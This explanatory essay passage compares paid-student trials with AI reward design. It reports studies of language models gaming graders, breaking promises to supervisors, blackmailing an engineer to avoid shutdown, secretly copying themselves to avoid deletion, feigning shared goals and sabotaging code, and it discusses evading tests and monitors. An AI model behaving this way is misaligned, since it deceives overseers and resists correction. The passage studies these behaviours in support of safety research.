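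When the grader and the developer want the same thing, a reward-seeking model looks exactly like one that is trying to do what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the two disagree:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In it, the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite style. The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law.
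2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks.
4. They compared how often each copy used the style.

If *R* is the share of programs that use a style *f*, the result is

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, other party does not) − *R*(other party wants *f*, grader does not)

Suppose *f* is putting text in double quotation marks. If the first copy does so in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the direction the grader prefers. A gap of zero would mean that swapping the preferences made no difference.

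The second party is essential because when the team changed only what the model believed about one party, the model often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. The team conveyed the grader's preference through documents instead of stating it in the task because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

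Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

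The team also gave the model a coding task that it could not finish honestly. To begin, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
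| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. For the early version, the odds of breaking the promise (the number of times the model broke it for each time it kept it) were 0.67 and 0.32, so changing what the model believed about the grader roughly doubled the odds. For the late version, the same change multiplied them by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

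This growth differs from the growth in Mexico, where Martinelli and colleagues found that the number of cheating students rose. The o3 results show that the model's dependence on the grader grew during training, but they don't show that promise-breaking did. Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate, and the early version broke it well over 40 percent of the time. Houston's students are a closer comparison, because the number of exercises they mastered rose and fell with the price.

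Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including that later versions might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that none adequately explained the trend. They also cite evidence from Anthropic that its Claude Fable 5 model showed increasing internal signs, over training, of tracking how easily it could exploit a task. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

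*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the o3 study's method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so the two results can both be correct. But the main evidence for growth during a run comes from a single model that OpenAI never released in that form, so it is too early to assume that every model follows the same path.

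### Why training can spread a habit

Copying in Mexico may have grown because students came to trust the payments or learned from one another how to copy. In reinforcement learning, training mechanically makes gaming more common when attempts that involve it earn more reward than others, even if the model discovers no new trick.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. Let *z* be 1 for an attempt that involves gaming and 0 for an honest one, and let *w* be the attempt's reward divided by the average reward. In a simple version of training, where each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share of gaming changes by

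Δ(average *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of *w*Δ*z*

The first term is selection, which is positive if gaming tends to earn more than honest work. The second term covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next within the same kind of attempt.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts involve gaming and these succeed 90 percent of the time, while honest attempts succeed 50 percent. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. After one round, gaming makes up 0.09/0.54, or about 17 percent of attempts. The table continues this invented example and adds two other invented ones. The second term is zero in all three.

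| Share of attempts that involve gaming | Honest attempts succeed 50% of the time | Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time | Honest attempts succeed 50% of the time, and the grader catches half of the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| After two rounds | 26% | 12% | 8% |
| After three rounds | 39% | 14% | 7% |

Gaming is less advantageous when honest work succeeds more often or monitoring improves, as in the copying model for Mexico. The AI example also shows that training can reward gaming only after it has appeared at least occasionally.

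*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation by training a model on grade-school mathematics problems for 20 steps. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate. The researchers set up the training so that the features of any given answer could not change, which removed the equation's second term. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it later moved, though the size and path of the change varied between features.

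None of these features was a form of gaming, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but not any particular rate of cheating. It does suggest one way training could have unintended effects. Selection depends on correlation, so a trait can spread because it accompanies correct answers, even if it does nothing to produce them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many kinds of tasks, such as reward-seeking. In a run with 100 equally common kinds of tasks, a trick that works on only one kind can earn its reward in about 1 percent of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could help throughout.

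An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking comes to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

If o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's, the prediction could help explain why the two models differed, but neither study tested this. None of the school trials varied the number of different rewards to see whether students became better at pleasing graders, so they offer no comparable test.

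### Training on cases like the test

Developers can create a counterpart to the unrewarded test by training a model on one set of cases and then checking its behavior on very different ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training meant to correct a problem that Anthropic had found in models from several companies. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behavior. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faced the dilemma itself.

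Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind those responses lowered it to 3 percent. Advice examples totaling 3 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, had as much effect as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test.

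The closest match among the school trials is Houston, where fifth graders improved mainly on the sections of the state mathematics test that the paid exercises covered. As in Houston, a model's narrow gain need not involve gaming, since the model can learn to avoid blackmail in one kind of story without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Much of Anthropic's training also used example responses, so it was more like drilling students on old exam papers than paying them for a score.

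A good result on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence of a broad change in behavior. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic also reports continued improvement on other behaviors in its automated assessment, which is better evidence that the change was broad. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model, which behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behavior, could pass a wide range of tests and still behave differently where it expects no grading.

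### Scores that depend on willingness

The surprise cash offers in American high schools raised scores by changing students' effort, not their knowledge. The promise test that Højmark and colleagues gave to o3 allows a similar comparison. The model needed the forbidden tool to finish the coding task, and the two copies of the late version differed only in the documents they were trained on. The large gap between them therefore probably reflects a difference in willingness rather than ability.

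A researcher who counted only finished tasks could easily have wrongly concluded that the copy that usually kept its promise was a weaker programmer. That copy was doing what it believed the grader rewarded, while the unpaid students probably had little reason to care about the test.

### From gaming to other misconduct

The school trials don't show whether pupils who get away with copying become less honest in general. Researchers in Mexico compared exam answers but didn't report whether copiers behaved worse outside the exam, and researchers in the other trials looked for harm mainly in motivation, attendance or other subjects.

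An AI system that learns to game its rewards can also begin to misbehave in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. Although the training did not directly reward any other misconduct, the model also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding assistant.

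Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations like those in the training, but it still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks on its own. As in Anthropic's blackmail test, good behavior in familiar cases did not reliably predict good behavior in others.

Højmark and colleagues found a milder kind of spread in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to game their tasks. They used the same method as with o3 and measured how often the models wrote a list in whichever of two ways the grader preferred.

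| Model | Gap in the grader's favor before training to game | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The choice between the two ways of writing a list is purely stylistic, so a model that had merely learned a few tricks for passing tests would have had no reason to change how it wrote lists. The results therefore suggest that the training made the models more attentive to what graders want. The change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's judgment that the gaming was less firmly established in that model.

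In Anthropic's study, MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented gaming from leading to wider misconduct by telling the model during training that gaming the tasks was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. Training still rewarded the model for gaming the tasks, and it still learned to do so.

A likely explanation is that the instruction changed what the model learned from the same behavior. A model that exploits a faulty test without permission is also defying the user, so rewarding the exploit can strengthen both that trick and a general tendency to act against people's wishes. If the user has given permission, the exploit follows the instructions, and training has less defiance to reward. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher asks the class to find a way around the lock on the answer cabinet may learn a useful trick for cheating, but has not practiced disobeying the teacher.

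This is consistent with the Price equation, in which selection acts on whatever tends to accompany high reward. When gaming is permitted, a model can earn high reward by gaming without disobeying. That doesn't prove this is how the method works, since several different changes inside the model could produce the same result.

A model given permission to exploit faulty tests still learns to exploit them. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalized in undesirable ways.

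Two proposals would take the idea further. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests teaching a model early that some of its training is intense skills practice, and labeling that training so that habits learned there are less likely to affect its values elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing a harmless form of reward-seeking for the model to adopt if flawed training rewards gaming. Both assume that training won't prevent all gaming, and try to limit what else the model learns from it.

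## What the trials imply for specifying AI rewards, and where the comparison fails

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior, to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, because nobody can foresee them all and some things are too hard to describe or measure. The paper also draws on the Holmström–Milgrom model that Fryer and Holden applied to Houston, in which an employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to weaken the reward for that part. Holmström and Milgrom's example is a teacher on a fixed salary, who has less reason to drill students for tests than one whose pay depends on the scores. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might reward speed less because they can't easily reward courtesy to other drivers.

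Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, compares AI training with raising children. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, he describes how his friend Tom Griffiths praised his own young daughter for sweeping up some trash. She then dumped it back on the floor to sweep it up again for more praise. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares the gaming of AI rewards to "teaching to the test".

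None of these works uses the trials that paid students, and no other AI research seems to either. Applying the trials to AI therefore means inferring from one field to another, and students and AI systems differ in ways that make some of the findings less applicable.

### Students decide, but training changes the model

A student offered payment already has goals and decides whether the money is worth the work. Training a model requires no such decision, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers directly, even if the model doesn't want the reward or know that it exists.

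The parts of the school research that depend on how students value money are a poor guide to AI. These include the failure of delayed payments in Chicago, the jump in exercises completed in Houston when the payment reached $6, and the debate over intrinsic motivation. The nearest AI counterpart to a late payment is a reward that comes only after a long series of steps, but the problem there is different, because it is hard to work out which steps deserve credit for the reward.

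Rewards may also have more lasting effects on a model than on students. The college students in Barrow and Rouse's study worked harder only while they could earn the money, but a model keeps what it learned after the rewards stop. The change can also spread to other behavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment* found this after reinforcement learning, and *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports something similar in models trained on examples of low-stakes reward hacking. Those models also gave some harmful answers, and in some cases tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying themselves.

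A designer therefore has to ask which tendencies could produce a high score. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever trash ends up in the bin. Training might strengthen a tendency to put trash away, or a tendency to do whatever the person keeping score seems to like. Both earn the same reward during training, and they may lead to different behavior only when nobody is keeping score.

The contrast with students isn't absolute, because the late version of o3 changed its behavior according to what it predicted the grader would reward, which is closer to a student responding to an offer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that an AI system in principle shares its designer's goal, whereas a worker has their own goals. But this advantage disappears once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

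### Students give up, but training can find shortcuts

New York's students took ten paid tests, couldn't say how to do better on the next one, and carried on as before. AI models make far more attempts during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A shortcut that turned up once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 500 times, even if rewarding it did not make it more common.

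DeepSeek's training method also gives rare successes a strong push. It compares the 16 attempts at a question with one another:

push = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If a rewarded attempt earns 1 and any other earns 0, the push toward each rewarded attempt depends on how many there are:

| Rewarded attempts out of 16 | Push toward each one |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
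| 1 | 3.87 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 |

Suppose a problem is so hard that every honest attempt fails, but one attempt in 16 exploits a fault in the grader. Training then reinforces the exploit almost four times as strongly as it reinforces a correct answer to a problem that the model solves half the time.

The lack of response in New York is therefore little reassurance about AI, since a reward that students ignored could still change a model. But a model can also fail to respond to a reward, as the table's first row shows. Christian describes a DeepMind program that beat people at many Atari video games but scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, because a player has to do many things right before earning any points and the program never did them all by chance.

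Models may also react to difficulty differently from students. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three models using a measure of how badly a task was going, derived from the models' internal activity as they read everyday stories, none of which involved cheating. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the measure rose over the turns before a model cheated. Moderately reducing the activity it tracked made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the measure couldn't distinguish cheating from honest failure.

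If these results hold more widely, a struggling AI model may cheat where a weak student in Amsterdam or Houston would have given up. The model of copying in Mexico also predicts more cheating when honest work would earn a low score.

### Effort and norms

The Houston model weighs students' effort against their rewards because studying tires them and takes time from other things. An AI system doesn't get tired, so we can't use the size of Houston's reading losses to predict how much it will neglect an unrewarded goal. But AI systems still have limited computing time and answer length, and a change that improves one kind of behavior can make another worse.

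Students also have scruples. In the third year in Mexico, about 70 percent of the students who were paid for their own scores didn't cheat. Some had no good opportunity, but others probably thought it was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this kind of restraint with the example of a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. The worker walks around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because of the law, concern for their reputation and a sense of guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

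Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect AI systems will need to consult human norms in a similar way. They don't think designers can simply write the norms into a reward, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

Today's language models have learned many such norms from their training text. But the models that METR caught gaming its tasks disavowed the same strategies when asked, so learning a norm isn't enough to make a model follow it, particularly if training rewards breaking it. The share of students who cheated in Mexico is therefore almost no help in predicting how often a given AI system will cheat.

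The findings that apply best to AI are more about the measure than the learner, because a test that can't distinguish understanding from a copied answer has the same weakness whether a student or an AI system takes it.

### Rewarding steps or results

The trial in India seems to favor rewarding the steps of an AI system's work over rewarding its final answers, and early AI research gave this idea some support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school mathematics in several ways. They counted wrong final answers, and human raters checked how often the reasoning behind a right answer had at least one wrong step. In each case below, a second model picked the best of 96 attempts.

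| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewarded by a learned judge of likely final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitated human solutions, then rewarded for final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitated human solutions, then rewarded for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The paper's summary contrasts 12.4 percent with 3.8 percent, which may overstate the effect of step rewards. The third row is as good as the fourth on reasoning, so the models may have benefited mainly from seeing worked solutions. The error rates are also uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw would reduce 12.4 percent to 2.1 percent and 3.8 percent to 0.5 percent.

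Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more human feedback, with 800,000 labels on individual solution steps. They trained one model to rate steps and used it to choose among many solutions written by another model. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the solutions chosen by the model trained on steps were correct 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for those chosen by a model trained on final answers.

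However, Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to get high step scores from the judge, so it had no chance to learn what the judge missed. The step score had not become a target, so Goodhart's law didn't yet apply.

DeepSeek did face that problem and decided against step judges. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that learned judges of either steps or results are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two more reasons from DeepSeek's work, which are that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the final answer and the format, and weighted the two rewards equally.

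R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody rewarded it for doing either. Economists had hoped that New York students paid for results would find their own best methods, but the students couldn't. A model that already solves some problems and makes millions of attempts may be better suited than students to rewards for results.

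Rewarding only results can also remove the reasoning from a model's output. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, the model's output shrank to nine tokens, just enough to earn both rewards, while its reward recovered to about its earlier level. The researchers call this reward hacking. The short output is adequate if only the choice matters, but it gives users no reasons to check.

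Newer work shows how step rewards go wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, partly with rewards for matching what human critics had said. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under a later version of the reward, it eventually began repeating the same critique. The reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final result fell.

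The way developers combine step scores also matters. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), adding the scores together is a main cause of such gaming, and using the lowest score reduces it substantially. In this invented example, a judge scores each step from 0 to 1:

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps, scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
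| One wrong step scored 0.1, plus five restatements of the question scored 0.9 each | 4.6 | 0.1 |

When the reward is a sum, padding the solution increases it. The program in India had the same problem with easy practice questions and solved it by paying for at most 13 answers per module.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes between a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is correct, and a program that checks the step against a fixed rule. The software in India was such a program, while the teachers who assessed effort in England were more like learned judges. The Indian result therefore supports rewarding steps that a program can check. It gives much weaker support for training a model to get high scores from a judge of its reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such training may teach the model to sound correct while becoming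 less reliable.

### Bonuses that can and can't be farmed

Designers sometimes add small bonuses for progress, called reward shaping, because a model may never reach a distant goal by chance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christian describes Danish researchers in the 1990s who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They gave it points for moving closer but took none away for moving farther, so it learned to ride in circles, earning points on the half of each circle that led toward the destination.

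Suppose the destination is 100 meters away and arriving earns 100 points. The program also earns a point for each meter it moves closer. One circle takes it 5 meters closer and then 5 meters farther away.

| Ride | No penalty for moving away | Lose a point per meter moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the destination | 200 | 200 |
| 60 circles without arriving | 300 | 0 |

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general rule in 1999. The designer gives each state of the world, *s*, a value Φ(*s*), known as its potential, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the destination. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state, *s*′, is

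γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the bonuses are added up with that weighting, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Over an endless ride, only −Φ of the starting state remains, whichever route the program takes. The bonus can therefore guide the program without changing which strategy is best.

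Christian summarizes the idea as rewarding states instead of actions. If Griffiths had praised his daughter for a clean floor, she would have gained nothing by dumping the trash back on it.

The Mexican program did not deduct money when students' scores dropped, which is why some students could earn more by deliberately scoring low in tenth grade. A rule like Ng, Harada and Russell's would have penalized the drop. AI developers have an advantage here because they can subtract points freely, while schools can rarely take money back from students.

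A small bonus can do a lot of harm if a system can collect it repeatedly. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the best strategy is to stay at an intermediate goal forever and collect a twentieth of the final reward at each step. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100, but the system can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the intermediate goal yields 5 per step, 50 times as much. A potential-based bonus would give no reward for staying, but it would not fix a final reward given for the wrong thing.

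### Goals that the reward leaves out

In Houston, the program paid for mathematics and reading scores fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when leaving a goal out of an AI system's reward does harm. They describe a website that cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, the results are:

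| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Reward at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises at first because revenue and engagement started low. It then falls as the system sacrifices more and more of the other two quantities for small gains in revenue and engagement. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they optimized language models on a proxy.

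Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something similar happens for any incomplete reward under three conditions:

- Every goal uses up limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for people.
- At least one omitted goal can fall far enough to do serious harm.

Pushing the reward to its limit then eventually brings people's welfare below any given level, provided the omitted goal can fall low enough. In the example, the loss stops at 14.1 because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero.

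The theorem describes the eventual outcome but gives no timescale. Houston paid students for only one year, and the strongest students showed no visible loss in reading. AI training can apply much more pressure than $2 per exercise, so it may produce outcomes further down the table.

R1-Zero is a small example of a reward that omitted a goal. DeepSeek rewarded the model for right answers but not for readability, and it mixed several languages in its reasoning. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

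Developers can't add every goal in this way. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the Holmström–Milgrom model to AI and calculate how far a reward distorts each quality of a model's work:

distortion = λ(*r*/*w*) + (1 − λ)

Here *w* is how much the designer values the quality, *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the model's behavior. If λ is 0.5, a quality that the evaluation rewards at twice its value to the designer has a distortion of 1.5, and a quality that the evaluation omits, so that *r* is zero, has a distortion of 0.5. Wang and Huang prove that the model will put too little effort into the omitted qualities.

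The paper calls this result "reward hacking", but it is closer to effort diversion. The result compares the model with a perfect one, so a model could neglect some qualities and still be much better than it was before training. The paper also assumes that total effort is fixed, whereas children in Houston may have worked harder overall.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools. With *T* tools, designers must consider at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that affect each other, where α is the share of pairs that do. If α is 0.5 and designers have one check per tool, they cover 5 of 10 qualities with 5 tools but only 20 of 115 with 20 tools. Coverage may not fall this quickly in practice, because one realistic test of a whole task can check many combinations at once.

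Choosing measures that reward the same honest work can help more than just adding measures. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) describes a class with a test and homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating on the test or copying homework improves only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one. If only the test counts, a student earns more by cheating. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points and cheating earns 3. But if an hour of cheating added 5 points, it would still earn more than studying, and the teacher would also have to make cheating harder.

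### Keeping one measure out of the reward

Most of the payment trials relied on an unrewarded test to distinguish learning from other responses to the payments, and AI researchers need one for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues would have missed most of the difference between their models if they had looked only at final answers. In the work on critiques, the model that wrote too many earned more reward in training but did worse on separate benchmarks.

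A test used to check a reward has to differ enough from the reward to reveal a problem. Lightman and colleagues used exams published after the model's original training data was collected, so the model couldn't have memorized the questions. The follow-up tests in Kenya differed more, because they covered other material and came years later.

Developers can also turn a measure into a target without including it in the reward, by using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, whose scores on a held-out test differ only by chance, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the versions' true level. The developer's choice makes the score misleading even though no model learned to game the test. Developers could avoid this by choosing a version with one test and evaluating it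 with another that they haven't used before.

Some unpaid school tests were hard to interpret because students made little effort. AI tests have a related problem, because a reward-seeking model may behave well only when it predicts that it will be graded. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation. The comparison requires a setting that the model doesn't identify as a test, and such settings become harder to create as models get better at recognizing tests.

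### Gaming that appears late

In Mexico, most of the increase in copying came after the first year. Several AI developers have also found that gaming appeared or became more likely late in training. The critique model began repeating itself only in the later stages, and the model that compared research ideas stopped explaining its choices after about 23,000 steps. A check early in training would have missed both problems. In a later stage of training R1, DeepSeek used a learned judge of human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use might lead to reward hacking.

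Reward-seeking grows during training often enough to plan for, but not always. It grew in o3, while the project on Olmo 3 found no such effect. Stopping training early also has a drawback, because a model may still be learning useful things when the gaming starts, as students in Mexico seem to have been.

Another option is to keep changing the reward, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare to a contract that both sides expect to renegotiate once they know more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designers reward the goals that would add the most value at each stage for the resources they use. At the start of the website example, a small amount of resources spent on revenue adds seven times as much value as the same amount spent on well-being. Once all four goals reach 5, that amount would add the same value whichever goal it was spent on, so the designers should stop. In the model,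 this approach guarantees an improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

Designers often change a reward only after they notice a problem. The researchers who found the repeated critiques told their judge to check for repetition, which dealt with that trick but not with others the model might discover. Wang and Huang compare this pattern to whack-a-mole.

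Developers could also watch for warning signs inside the model. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest tracking their measure of how badly a task is going, which might show that a model is likely to cheat before this is visible in its score. But if developers rewarded models for keeping that measure low, it would become another proxy, and a model could learn to lower it without becoming more honest.
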